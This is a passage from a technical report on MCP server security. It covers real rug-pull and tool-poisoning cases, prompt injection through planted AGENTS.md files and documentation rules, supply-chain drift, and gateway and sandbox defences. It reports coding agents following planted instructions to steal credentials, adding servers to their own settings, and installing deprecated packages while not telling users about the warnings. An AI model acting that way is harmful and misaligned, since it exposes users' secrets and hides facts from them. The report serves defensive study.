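3. The client requested the tool definitions or a prompt template again.
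4. The server returned altered text, which instructed the agent to look for private keys, cloud credentials and command history, and to hide this from the user.

Fogel found the trigger in the server's public source code and confirmed it by sending the live server harmless text. He does not report testing whether a real agent connected to the server would follow the altered instructions. The experiments on tool poisoning make it plausible that one would, but they did not measure how often agents follow this particular text.

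Fogel describes the delay as a way of evading researchers, because a brief test might end before the third call. A tester could have made three calls in a few seconds, but would then have had to request the definitions or a prompt template again to see the change, because the tool results stayed harmless. A scanner that read the definitions only once, on connecting, would have missed it. A gateway that compared new definitions with the approved ones could have detected it, as could a client that pinned the approved definitions.

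Reading the source code would have revealed the trigger before installation, and Fogel found that the remote server behaved as its published source indicated. In Deadbugz, a condition already in the code therefore turned the definitions malicious without a new version of the server.

No victim is known. When Fogel reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed and four were still open, and GitHub recorded no merges. This is good evidence that the main delivery route failed, but someone could still have connected to the server independently. Fogel gives no count of connections.

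The operator's purpose is also uncertain. The operator published the malicious source code and linked the account to a profile on X, which is unusual for a thief. The altered instructions contained a Bitcoin address, but Fogel does not treat it as evidence that anyone made a payment. Deadbugz counts as an attack in circulation because the operator submitted the server to real projects, but there is evidence only of an attempt.

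### ContextCrush: hostile text from an honest server

An attacker may not need to publish a server if a trusted one will deliver the attacker's text. Context7, an MCP server run by the company Upstash, gives coding agents up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it has been downloaded more than 8 million times from npm.

Context7's Custom Rules feature let library maintainers add advice for AI assistants. Noma Labs found that the service passed these rules to agents unchanged. An attacker could register a library with a GitHub account, add malicious rules, and wait for a developer's agent to look up the library. The agent would then receive the attacker's instructions alongside legitimate documentation. Noma Labs named the flaw ContextCrush.

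In the researchers' demonstration, the planted rules directed a coding agent to search for `.env` files, which often hold passwords and other secrets. They then directed it to send the files' contents to a repository the attacker controlled and delete local files under the pretext of cleaning up. Infosecurity Magazine gives no success rate for the attack.

Noma Labs disclosed the ContextCrush flaw on 18 February 2026. Upstash began work on it the next day and released a fix on 23 February that included rule filtering. There is no evidence that any attacker exploited the flaw, so it counts as a demonstration, like Invariant Labs' earlier experiment with GitHub issues.

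A reviewer of Context7 could have found the design flaw by asking where the rules came from and whether anyone checked them, but could not have found a malicious rule that an attacker added a month later. The server's popularity would not have helped either, because it gave no information about the person who wrote a particular library's documentation. Noma Labs also warned that attackers could manipulate the rankings and trust scores that make a library look credible.

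### A planted file that bypassed vetting

In October 2026, Forever Security reported an attack in which a coding agent could add a malicious server to its own settings without anyone having chosen or reviewed the server first. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the report to 22 October.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes an attack that used an AGENTS.md file, a text file that developers put in project folders to tell coding agents how to work there. Forever Security found the malicious file in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as ordinary engineering guidelines and meant for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. An agent on the customer's computer followed the file's instructions and tried to install a malicious npm package called function-color, but Forever Security's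 software blocked the installation.

The attempted installation was observed, but the researchers could not establish how the file had reached the computer. A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, and TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers only assumed this had happened.

Forever Security then reproduced the attack in a lab. When someone opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, the agent first added a server called "project tools" to its settings and then installed the package. The settings applied to the whole computer, so later Codex sessions loaded the attacker's server even in unrelated projects.

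The attack succeeded in more than 90% of attempts. Most of the tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real malware only once, inside an isolated virtual machine. Codex followed the file's instructions only if the user had previously worked in the Downloads folder, because it ignores such files in folders it does not trust. The length and dullness of the text also seem to have mattered, since the file was 13 kilobytes and the researchers report that Codex refused a short request to install the package.

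The researchers wrote a different file for Anthropic's Claude Code, which they found much harder to fool. About half the time, the agent changed a setting so that its requests to the model went to a server the researchers controlled, which revealed the user's login token. That server posed as the AI model's own service, so the result is not another example of a malicious MCP server, but it does show that an agent may follow instructions in a planted file to change its own settings.

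Forever Security also reports that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder. These customers may not be typical of other users, and the figure does not measure how many people have a malicious instruction file in that folder.

The researchers argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions file in its folder. But a host could require the user's approval before an agent edits the list of servers it will start. That would have interrupted the Codex attack without preventing the agent from following a project's ordinary instructions. The researchers recommend that organisations check their agents' settings for servers that nobody on staff added. A list of approved servers gives little protection if an agent can add others that nobody checks against the list.

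### What case reports can and cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to show that an attack happens outside the laboratory. postmark-mcp is such a case for rug pulls, and Deadbugz is one for servers that wait for a set number of calls. The companies that reported these cases sell security products, but others can check their claims about the code because Snyk published the code of postmark-mcp and the source of the Deadbugz server was public. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in an open database of software security problems, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version of postmark-mcp, with Google's open-source security team as its source.

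Such cases cannot show how common the attacks are, because calculating a rate also requires the number of servers examined. Koi presented its second discovery, within a week of the first, as evidence of a growing pattern. Attacks may well have been increasing, but Koi could also have found the second case because it searched harder after finding the first.

Security companies' products also influence which attacks they find. Koi watches packages for suspicious changes and found two servers that had become malicious through an update. Forever Security monitors coding agents and found one following instructions in a planted file. Neither method is well suited to detecting a remote server whose operator changes hidden code but leaves the tool definitions alone, so the absence of that attack from these reports is weak evidence that it is rare.

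Commercial interests can affect how security companies describe the harm and the remedy. Koi followed its estimate of stolen emails with an advertisement for a product that blocks malicious packages. Snyk recommended its own scanner, MCP-Scan, while acknowledging that postmark-mcp worked through malicious code rather than text aimed at the model. That scanner would mainly have examined the `sendEmail` definition, which gave no sign of the theft. Snyk also gave sound advice to uninstall the package and replace exposed passwords.

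The reports probably undercount attacks, because successful thefts may go undetected and victims may not want publicity. But they may also exaggerate the damage from the attacks they describe, especially when a company estimates the number of victims from downloads. None of the attack reports in circulation identifies a person or organisation that lost data, so a company cannot reliably use them to estimate its own likely losses.

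## How installed servers change in real deployments

Ordinary servers also change after approval, usually for harmless reasons such as a bug fix in a library. But after each change, users run a version the reviewer never examined, so how long a vetting result stays valid depends on how often servers change.

### One release with 15 sets of dependencies

In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on an administrator's workstation in a lab at Corelight, a network security company. AI coding assistants on the workstation used several MCP servers, each set to an exact version in its configuration entry. James Lagermann, Corelight's director of technical alliances, found that one server had still run with 15 different sets of dependencies in five weeks. Of its 69 packages, 23 had changed version, including a cryptography library, a library for login tokens and the MCP software development kit.

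If the changes were evenly spaced, a review of the complete server would have been out of date after about two and a half days. Help Net Security mentions no malicious code in any of the 15 sets. But a malicious package could have done serious damage, because that workstation's MCP servers had access to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and connected to them over 1,600 times in one week.

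The changes came from uvx, a package launcher. Given a single configuration line, it fetches a Python package and starts it. Suppose an invented weather server has the entry `uvx weather-mcp@1.4.0`. Each time the assistant starts the server, the following happens:

1. The launcher looks for a cached environment, a folder in which it has already installed this release and its dependencies. If it finds one, it starts the server from there and nothing changes.
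2. Otherwise, it downloads version 1.4.0 and reads the list of libraries that the package declares. Such a list often gives ranges, such as "2.0 or later", rather than exact versions.
3. For each library, it picks a version from PyPI that fits the range, usually the newest. It then does the same for the libraries that those libraries need.
4. It starts the server, which still reports version 1.4.0.

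Two builds in the same week could then differ like this:

| Package | Declared requirement | Monday's build | Thursday's build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather server | Exactly 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 | 1.4.0 |
| Web library | 2.0 or later | 2.3.1 | 2.3.2 |
| Login library | 1.5 or later | 1.8.0 | 1.9.0 |

The project behind Corelight's server supplied a lock file with hashes, but the launcher skipped it and installed from the declared requirements, so it chose the versions of about 60 packages again at each rebuild. Rebuilds were less frequent than starts. The assistant started one server 162 times in a week, mostly from the cache, but the cache held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

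Narrower version ranges would not have solved the problem. *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, a post by Stacklok, which packages MCP servers in containers, notes that the attackers used patch releases, the small updates that normally fix bugs. The range `~1.2.3` excludes version 1.3.0 but accepts 1.2.4, so it would have admitted a malicious patch.

Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or build of a ready-to-run image. Some of these 23 would change more slowly than the server in the lab, because they change only when somebody reinstalls or rebuilds them. The 35 servers were not a random sample. Lagermann adds that every administrator he has talked to used at least one server with this problem,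 but he doesn't say how many administrators he talked to.

He notified the maintainers or the services that share the 23 servers. One company that hosts an exchange for AI agents now checks submissions for the problem, and one vendor is repackaging its server.

### Frozen servers keep old flaws

Corelight also tested the remedy by freezing five servers. It fixed each one to a single commit (a recorded state of the source code), installed it once from a lock file with hashes, launched it directly and turned off update checks. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started these servers 457 times, and the installed packages always matched those from the first day. This is expected of software that nobody updates, so the test mainly confirms that no other mechanism was replacing packages.

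Freezing a server's packages can leave it with old flaws, because a lock file is only as recent as the maintainer's last update. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them were important for security.

Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. This keeps the delay short for flaws already catalogued, but it requires a maintainer to do the work. An organisation that freezes a server without such a maintainer has to do the checking itself.

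### The worm on PyPI in June 2026

Fetching new packages automatically is dangerous when an attacker has hijacked one of them. The Shai-Hulud worm spreads by stealing credentials from developers' computers and using them to infect the packages those developers can publish. According to SecurityWeek's *Over 100 NPM, PyPI Packages Hit in New Shai-Hulud Supply Chain Attacks*, the group behind the worm released its source code in mid-May 2026. New variants appeared from 1 June, and one, called Hades, spread through PyPI.

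In *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, Raj (2026) analysed part of this attack for the security company Endor Labs. On 8 June, attackers uploaded malicious versions of six established scientific packages in under a minute. The malicious code was in a compiled part of each package, so a reviewer who read only the Python source would have missed it. It stole cloud credentials and SSH keys, and looked specifically for the keys of AI coding assistants. Endor Labs reports that all six versions were quarantined within 30 minutes.

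None of those six packages was an MCP server, but the same campaign included packages with MCP in their names. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* lists five: instructor-mcp, langchain-core-mcp, openai-mcp, ray-mcp-server and tiktoken-mcp. Socket, which sells protection against malicious packages, thinks several of the MCP-themed packages were bait for developers looking for popular tools.

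Checking a package's publisher may expose a fake but not a hijacked release of a real project, and the records for tiktoken-mcp leave unclear which it was. OSV's *MAL-2026-5326* (2026) includes a finding by Amazon's vulnerability scanner that the package imitated OpenAI's tiktoken library and copied its author's name. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1075* (2026) instead describes malicious releases published with stolen credentials. These accounts can both be true if the attackers used a stolen account to publish an imitation. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1074* (2026) uses the same wording about stolen credentials for ray-mcp-server, so the wording is weak evidence that tiktoken-mcp was an established project.

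None of these accounts names an MCP server that picked up the worm through a changed dependency. The risk to a drifting server can still be estimated roughly from Corelight's figures. Nineteen builds in five weeks is one every 44 hours. If a malicious version of one of the server's dependencies is available for 30 minutes, the chance that a given computer rebuilds during that time is about 0.5 / 44, or 1.1%. For 100 computers that rebuild independently, the chance that at least one installs it is:

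`1 − (1 − 0.011)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 67%`

A launcher that ignored releases less than a day old would have avoided all six packages in Raj's analysis. Checking for a signature might not have helped. Raj found that the worm could use a victim's build system to obtain a valid signing certificate and publish a false record of how a package was made.

A later offshoot of the worm also put reviewers at risk. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* describes an MCP server entry called V.A.P.E that linked to a clean package on PyPI and an infected repository on GitHub. A scan of the package would have found nothing. Opening the repository in Claude Code or the editor VS Code ran the malware, even if a reviewer only wanted to inspect the source code.

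### Agents that install abandoned servers

A server can also become unsafe without changing, if someone finds a flaw in it after its maintainers have stopped maintaining it. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes research on this by Glow Labs, part of the security company Glow, published in November 2026. The researchers read transcripts of real sessions with AI coding agents and found agents installing or suggesting deprecated servers, which their makers no longer recommend. Glow named this pattern MCPhantom.

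In one example, a developer wanted an MCP server for GitHub. GitHub maintains its own, but the agent chose an old Anthropic reference server from a repository that the maintainers had archived in May 2025. Glow attributes such choices in 98% of the sessions to the model recalling the package's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name.

Glow examined only sessions in which a deprecated server was installed or suggested. The 98% figure therefore describes the apparent reason for those choices, and the study cannot show how often agents choose abandoned servers across all sessions. Glow saw the pattern in several products and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so it is not confined to one developer's model.

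The researchers found four serious flaws in the old reference servers. The worst is in a server for controlling a web browser. It lets an attacker use prompt injection to run any command on the user's computer, even though the user approved only web browsing. The maintainers replied that the repository was no longer maintained. Glow knows of no attack that has used these flaws.

The abandoned packages that Glow counted are still being downloaded, with more than 17.3 million downloads from npm since July 2025. npm allows an owner to remove a package only if it had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week, it has only one owner, and no other public package depends on it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in one week and six owners, so it did not meet these conditions.

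npm can show a deprecation warning, but an agent may disregard it. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the warning, installed the package anyway and did not tell the user. An organisation can avoid some of these cases by approving one server for each service and including deprecation status in its criteria. For servers it has already approved, it would need to repeat that check, because a package may be deprecated later.

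### Remote servers that disappear

The available measurements of remote servers cover which ones are online more than how they change. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched eleven public sources for possible addresses in July 2026 and confirmed 640 MCP servers over four scans. Of the 464 that responded on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) did not respond as MCP servers three days later.

This figure measures availability, not whether servers changed their behaviour. A server that disappears may return with the same code, and one that stays online may have received new code. Padilla suggests that many of the missing servers were temporary, such as test deployments or programs on developers' laptops. He also sees the turnover as a sign of rapid deployment without security review, but an external scan cannot show whether anyone reviewed a server.

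The scanning itself may also explain part of the drop. Between 18 and 21 July, the number of confirmed servers rose from 140 to 464, although the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%. So many servers are unlikely to have come online in three days, so the count probably depends heavily on how well each scan worked. A server that moved to a new address would also have been counted as missing.

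Estimates of the total number of servers vary just as much. Padilla's search of Censys data on 1 May 2026 returned about 21,000 results, far more than the 12,520 that Kale cited from Censys for late April. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with 28,715 candidates and confirmed 7,973 live servers by exchanging MCP messages with them.

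### Who could alter a remote server

Zhou and colleagues found that 40.55% of the servers they confirmed let anyone call their tools without authentication. Most of those they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations. Open access lets strangers use a server, but it does not normally let them change what the server sends to other people.

An outsider who can run commands on a server's machine may be able to replace the server's code, depending on the permissions of the process. Everyone who had approved that server would then receive the attacker's tool definitions and results from the usual address. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run commands without requiring credentials. Padilla sent only harmless test commands and did not try to alter a server. The count does not show how many servers are at risk, since one server can offer several such tools.

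Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that use OAuth, a standard way for users to give a program access to their accounts, and found at least one flaw in every server. Many of the flaws could expose private information or let an attacker take over a user's account. But the researchers assumed the server itself was not compromised, so their results don't show how easily an attacker could alter a server or impersonate one.

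### The missing rate of changed definitions

None of these studies reports how often approved tool definitions change, or how often those changes are malicious. Corelight counted package versions, and a new library version usually does not change a tool's description.

Padilla's software came closest to measuring changed definitions. It requested each server's tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after calling a tool, and looked for changes that the server had not announced. But Padilla combined the results with those of other tests for tool poisoning, such as searches for suspicious wording, and reported only that 47 of 414 servers were flagged by at least one of these tests. The test would also have missed most later changes. For example, a single call would not have triggered the change in Deadbugz, which happened after three calls.

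A useful study would record the definitions from the same servers for months, using the same account each time, because a server may offer different tools to different users. Someone would then have to read the changes and judge which were malicious. The sample would need to be large. If malicious changes affected 0.3% of servers a year, a year-long study of 1,000 servers would still have about a 5% chance of including none. At that rate, an organisation with 50 approved servers could expect one malicious change about every seven years.

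## How a gateway inspects live tool calls

A gateway that inspects traffic can compare tool definitions with the approved ones whenever the server sends them, while a periodic review finds a change only at the next review. The gateway can also examine each call and result. *MCP Security* (2025), a guide from Docker, which makes such a gateway, argues that checks belong at the gateway because the same prompt may lead to different tool calls on different occasions.

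### An invoice on its way through the gateway

Suppose an accounts employee asks an agent to email the September invoice to a client. The host connects to the gateway as if it were an MCP server, and the gateway connects to the real email server as a client. Every MCP message between them therefore stops at the gateway, which could run a program like this:

```text
when the server returns its tool list:
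    for each tool:
        fingerprint = SHA-256(standard form of the definition)
        if the fingerprint is approved for this server:
            pass the definition to the host
        else:
            withhold the tool and queue it for review

when the host sends a tool call:
    if the tool is withheld:
        log the call and return an error
    decision = the strictest of
        policy(caller, tool, arguments)
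        scan(arguments) for secrets and injected instructions
    if decision is "ask": decision = a person's answer
    if decision is "block": log the call and return an error
    if decision is "redact": remove the flagged text
    result = forward the call to the server
    verdict = scan(result) for secrets and injected instructions
    allow, redact, ask a person about, or block the result
    log the call, the decisions and the outcome
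```

Redaction is useful when the agent needs a result that contains something like a customer's card number. Investigators can use the log to reconstruct what the agent asked for, but the log also becomes another place where sensitive text is kept.

Docker's gateway can verify a server's signature before starting the server. Administrators can also attach interceptors, which are programs that run before or after a tool call. Docker suggests using them to check arguments before the call and remove personal data from the result afterwards.

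### Comparing tool definitions

A server can send the same tool definition in different forms, for example with the fields of its input schema reordered. Field order has no meaning in JSON, but changing it changes an ordinary hash and would raise a false alarm. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production*, an engineer's account of building a platform on MCP, includes code that sorts the tools by name and the fields alphabetically at every level before computing a SHA-256 hash. For production use, it recommends the RFC 8785 standard, which also specifies how to write numbers and strings. Definitions with the same content then produce the same hash, while even one added word still changes it.

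The fingerprint reveals a change but not whether the change is harmful. A gateway that also keeps the approved text can show a reviewer exactly what changed. InfoQ recommends approving cosmetic changes automatically and sending material ones to a person, which reduces the number of approval requests.

But automatic approval is risky for tool descriptions because the model reads every word, and an attacker can disguise a poisoned sentence as a small clarification. Treating any change of wording as material would be safer.

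The comparison also protects users only if the approved version is safe. InfoQ's sample code stores the first definitions it receives without requiring anyone's approval, so it would accept a tool that was poisoned from the start. Trail of Bits' wrapper, mcp-context-protector, requires a person to review the definitions first. It makes terminal control characters visible during the review, because an attacker can use them to hide text from someone reading in a terminal.

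According to its documentation, Trail of Bits' *mcp-context-protector* checks the server's general instructions, tool descriptions and input schemas for changes. It blocks only the affected tool when a tool changes, but blocks the whole server when the general instructions change, because those instructions can affect how the model uses every tool.

The wrapper identifies a server by its web address or by the exact command that starts it. If the command stays the same, a new version of the package counts as the same server, and the wrapper lets it run as long as the definitions match. Even a trivial change to the command requires a new approval.

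### One policy decision

The invented accounts department might have this policy for its email tool:

```yaml
tool: send_email
caller: accounts-team
recipient:
  in client list: allow
  anyone else: ask
secret in any argument: block
```

The agent now calls `send_email` with the recipient `new.contact@client.example`. The gateway evaluates the call as follows:

| Check | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
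| Tool definition | Matches the approved fingerprint | Allow |
| Caller | Belongs to the accounts team | Allow |
| Recipient | Not in the client list | Ask |
| Secrets | None found | Allow |

The strictest decision applies, so the gateway asks the employee for approval and should display the full message and recipient address. The new contact may be genuine, or a planted instruction may have changed the address, and the employee can judge this better than the gateway can. If the message had contained an access key, the gateway would have blocked it without asking.

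To apply this policy, the gateway must identify the caller. The client's self-reported name is not enough, so an organisation normally connects the gateway to an identity provider, the system that handles its staff logins.

Asking a person to approve a tool call works only if they read the prompt. Anthropic's users approved about 93% of permission prompts, according to company figures quoted in *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), a post on the blog of the gateway vendor Zuplo. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. But Anthropic reported that people paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. A policy that requires approval only for emails to unknown recipients will probably get more careful answers than one that requires it for every email.

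### Rules, classifiers, judges and sequences

The policy check compares exact values, such as a recipient with a list. Scanning for secrets and injected instructions is harder because the gateway has to interpret free text. Four methods are common:

| Method | What it examines | Main cost | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Patterns such as the format of an access key | Little computing, but someone must maintain the rules | Reworded or encoded text |
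| Trained classifier | A text's resemblance to known attacks | Running a small model on each text, and collecting training examples | Attacks unlike the examples |
| Language-model judge | The meaning of a text and, if supplied, the user's request | A model call, with its delay and price | Text that misleads the judge as well as the agent |
| Sequence check | Several calls and results together | Storing earlier calls and, for some methods, learning normal behaviour | Harm within one permitted call |

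A language-model judge shares the agent's basic weakness, because it has to read the attacker's text to assess it. If another company runs the judge, the organisation also sends that company its tool results, which may include confidential documents.

Some systems reduce the processing required by using the methods in stages. *MCP-DPT*, which reviews 13 defences, describes a proxy called MCP-Guard that first applies fixed patterns to catch obvious attacks. A classifier then examines what remains, and a language model decides only the uncertain cases. *Securing the Tool Layer* (Yergattikar, 2026) presents ShieldMCP, which checks both the structure of a call and whether it fits the user's intent.

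Sequence checks can detect threats that a scan of a single message cannot. Suppose the accounts agent reads the full customer table in one call and emails a summary to an outside address in the next. The policy may permit both calls because employees regularly need both, but together they could be a theft. MCIP-Guardian, another system in the MCP-DPT review, records the sender and receiver of each transfer of information, the person the information concerns, its type and the conditions of the transfer. A model then judges whether the transfer is appropriate in that context.

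Simpler sequence checks count events. *McpVanguard MCP Server*, the documentation of an open-source gateway, describes optional limits on the rate of calls, the number of risky decisions and repeated blocked attempts within a session. Other methods build a baseline of each server's normal behaviour, such as the outside addresses it contacts and the amount of data it moves. InfoQ estimates that the baseline takes two to three weeks of traffic to settle. If the server is malicious during those weeks, its bad behaviour becomes part of the baseline.

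All these detectors produce false alarms, so a gateway needs a way to recover from them. When mcp-context-protector flags a possible injection in a tool result, it stores the result in a quarantine file and returns an explanation to the host. The user can inspect the result in a separate program and release it for the agent to retrieve. This scan runs only if the user has chosen a detector, but the comparison of definitions is always on.

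### Where to put the inspector

A wrapper such as mcp-context-protector sits between a host and one server, which can be local or remote. It uses the same protocol as both, so neither needs changes, and an individual developer can install it without waiting for anyone else. But in an organisation, each user's configuration has to start the server through the wrapper, and any server a user adds directly is unprotected.

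A network proxy serves many users from one place. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) describes an open-source example made by Stacklok. ToolHive's gateway puts several MCP servers behind one address, with a shared login and call records. ToolHive also runs each server in its own container, a closed-off environment with a small permission file and none of the user's local credentials. This works even for servers distributed only as ordinary packages.

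ToolHive's container protection takes little effort to set up, but its identity checks, access policies and audit records require connections to the organisation's own login and monitoring systems. Help Net Security notes that a user on a laptop without those systems gets a sandbox "and not much else".

A hook in the host can read the whole conversation, so it can check whether a call serves the user's stated purpose. Trail of Bits cites AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, as an example of such a tool, and acknowledges that its own wrapper cannot use it. The company chose not to have the model pass the conversation to the wrapper, because that would break the separation MCP is meant to maintain between servers and the conversation.

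A host hook can also cover tools built into the host, such as a coding agent's ability to run shell commands, which produce no MCP messages. In a test at Anthropic, a red team persuaded an employee to start Claude Code with a prompt that told it to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude Code complied in 24 of 25 attempts. An article from Zuplo treats this as an argument for gateways, but an MCP gateway would have examined the transfer only if the agent had used an MCP tool for it. However, each host's developer has to provide a hook, and an organisation with five different hosts may end up maintaining five sets of rules.

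MCP-DPT, a taxonomy of where to place defences, divides an MCP installation into six layers: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network, and the registries and supply chain. For each of 49 attacks, it identifies a primary layer, where the attack could be prevented earliest, and a secondary layer, which could contain the damage if prevention fails. In its example of a rug pull, where a tool's behaviour changes after approval, the primary defence is at the registry and approval stage. Reviewers there can check the tool only as it was at approval, so the host provides the secondary defence.

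A gateway has no layer of its own in this scheme. It can take over some of the host's and client's work, such as enforcing permissions and checking responses, but it can't change how the model reasons or what a registry accepts. The paper's table lists 11 of the 13 defences as addressing tool poisoning and only one as addressing an attacker who intercepts network traffic. These counts show which attacks a product could stop, but the researchers did not test how often it would succeed.

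### What MCP messages leave out

A gateway can record that an agent called a tool and what the tool returned. Anand points out in the conference talk *Auditing MCP Tool Calls at the Kernel Level* that neither message shows what the server did between the call and the response. A server can read ten files and report one, and the gateway has no independent evidence of the other nine.

In Deadbugz, the campaign that Pillar Security reported in August 2026, the server returned altered tool definitions after three calls. Those definitions had to pass through the gateway to reach the model. A gateway that compared every tool list with the approved fingerprints would have withheld them, even if no scanner had recognised the new text as malicious.

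According to its documentation, mcp-context-protector makes this comparison when a connection starts and again when the server announces a change. A dishonest server can skip the announcement, so a gateway should check every new tool list. Deadbugz could also deliver its instructions through a prompt template, which mcp-context-protector's documented comparison does not include. A gateway that fingerprints only tools would have to rely on a text scanner to catch those instructions.

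The postmark-mcp attack did not alter the tool definition, and the hidden recipient appeared in neither the call nor the result. The policy in the invoice example would have allowed the call if the client was on the list.

A gateway can also miss attacks that exploit security flaws in non-malicious servers. InfoQ describes CVE-2026-26118, a flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for its Azure cloud service. An attacker could supply a web address in place of a cloud resource's identifier, and the server would send that address a request containing its own access token. A gateway could have rejected the web address if someone had written a rule for it, but the server's outgoing request would not have passed through the gateway. Microsoft fixed the flaw in March 2026.

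### Confining the server's process

The operating system handles much of the activity that MCP messages leave out. To open a file or make a network connection, a program has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Confinement software sets rules for these requests.

Consider the invented weather server again. Its user permits it to read its own program folder and connect to the forecast service. A malicious update then tries to steal the user's SSH key:

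1. The server asks the kernel to open the key file.
2. The kernel compares the file's location with the permitted folders.
3. The location is outside them, so the kernel refuses and the server receives an error.
4. If the server tries to contact the attacker's machine anyway, the network rule blocks the connection.

None of these steps depends on recognising malicious text or on the user noticing anything. On Linux, a feature called Landlock can restrict a program to certain folders and network ports, and another called seccomp can forbid whole types of system call. When a decision depends on details that a fixed rule can't cover, such as the arguments of a program the server tries to start, the kernel can pause the request while a supervising program decides whether to allow it, though this takes longer.

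Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic confines MCP servers at the operating-system level. Unlike the similarly named MCP-Guard, it does not depend on what the server reports in its messages. Containers such as ToolHive's confine servers more broadly. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends running every server in a container with read-only files by default, a list of permitted network destinations, limits on memory and processing, and no credentials from the user's machine.

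Confinement could have prevented much of the harm from the reverse shells found on npm and PyPI, because the shells had to connect to an outside address that no user would have permitted. The rules would have had to apply during installation too, since one of the shells opened then. InfoQ warns that a network rule in Kubernetes, a system for running containers, has no effect unless the installed network software enforces it, and some default installations don't.

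The kernel would not have stopped postmark-mcp, because the stolen copy left through the permitted connection to Postmark. Data also left through a permitted address in an incident with Anthropic's Cowork product. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty in its announcement of Shirudo, a Linux security tool developed with Cisco. An attack and a legitimate request may use the same operation, so blocking it can take the whole service offline.

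To catch the extra recipient, a defender would have to compare the agent's call with the actual request to Postmark. They could build a proxy that decrypts the request and checks that its recipients match those in the call. The proxy would need separate rules for each service's request format, so comparing versions of the package's code is simpler in this case.

Writing good permissions is also laborious, because permissions that are too narrow stop the server from working and ones that are too wide offer little protection. In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, Adam, Lu and colleagues address this with a system that analyses a tool's code to find its effects, such as its network use, and then runs the tool in a sandbox that checks those effects against a policy. The system needs the tool's code, so it can't help the user of a remote server. In general, only the operator can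 confine a remote server.

A sensor inside the server can provide more detail than monitoring from the kernel. Help Net Security's *Open-source MCP server monitoring for Python apps* (2026) describes a sensor from the security company BlueRock that records MCP messages, other programs the server starts and every Python module it loads. For each module, it stores the file's hash and, where available, the version, so it could have recorded the changing dependencies at Corelight. The free release only records events, and BlueRock sells blocking in its paid platform. The sensor runs in the same process as the code it monitors, so malicious code may be able to interfere with it.

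### The gateway as a target

An inspecting gateway has to read traffic that is otherwise encrypted. It often also stores the credentials for the servers behind it, so users don't need their own copies. An attacker who takes over the gateway may therefore be able to read everyone's tool calls and access many services. If the gateway fails, the agents that depend on it lose access to their tools.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway to AI models and MCP servers, let users add a local MCP server by supplying the command to start it, and ran that command on the gateway's own machine without checking it. OX Security reported this flaw, CVE-2026-30623, in April 2026 as part of its research on commands in MCP configurations.

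*Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), LiteLLM's own account of the flaw, stresses that an attacker needed a valid key for the gateway. But *CVE-2026-30623* (INCIBE, 2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10, and the details displayed by Intruder show that this score assumes an attacker doesn't need to log in. LiteLLM has an interest in making the flaw sound less serious, but OX Security's advisory also called it an authenticated attack, so LiteLLM's account is probably right.

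Requiring a key offers limited protection if an organisation gives keys to many employees and programs. A closely related flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affected two functions for previewing an MCP server before saving it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) says that any valid key was enough to run a command through these functions, whatever the user's role. Cybersecurity Help's *OS Command Injection in LiteLLM* (2026) reports that attackers have exploited the flaw, but names no victims.

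LiteLLM's fix allows only a short list of launch programs, including `npx`, `python` and `docker`. It checks the program against the list again each time it starts a server, which also covers configurations saved before the update. The preview functions now require an administrator's key. Since `npx` can launch any package, restricting who can add servers probably reduces the risk more than the list does.

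The tools around a gateway need the same precautions. An InfoQ article describes a team whose own MCP testing program was open to the internal network without a login, a flaw that took twenty minutes to fix. An organisation should also give the gateway separate, limited credentials for each service, so that one stolen token doesn't give access to all of them.

### What the July 2026 revision changes for gateways

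The tool's name is now in an HTTP header, so ordinary web infrastructure can apply rules that block a tool or limit how often each customer uses it. A header can also repeat a selected argument, such as a region. The Agentic AI Foundation writes that before the revision, in most cases it had seen, nobody wrote such rules and MCP traffic passed through unchecked.

Relying on the headers alone creates a new risk, because the header and the body could name different tools:

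```http
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_records

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_records", "arguments": {}}}
```

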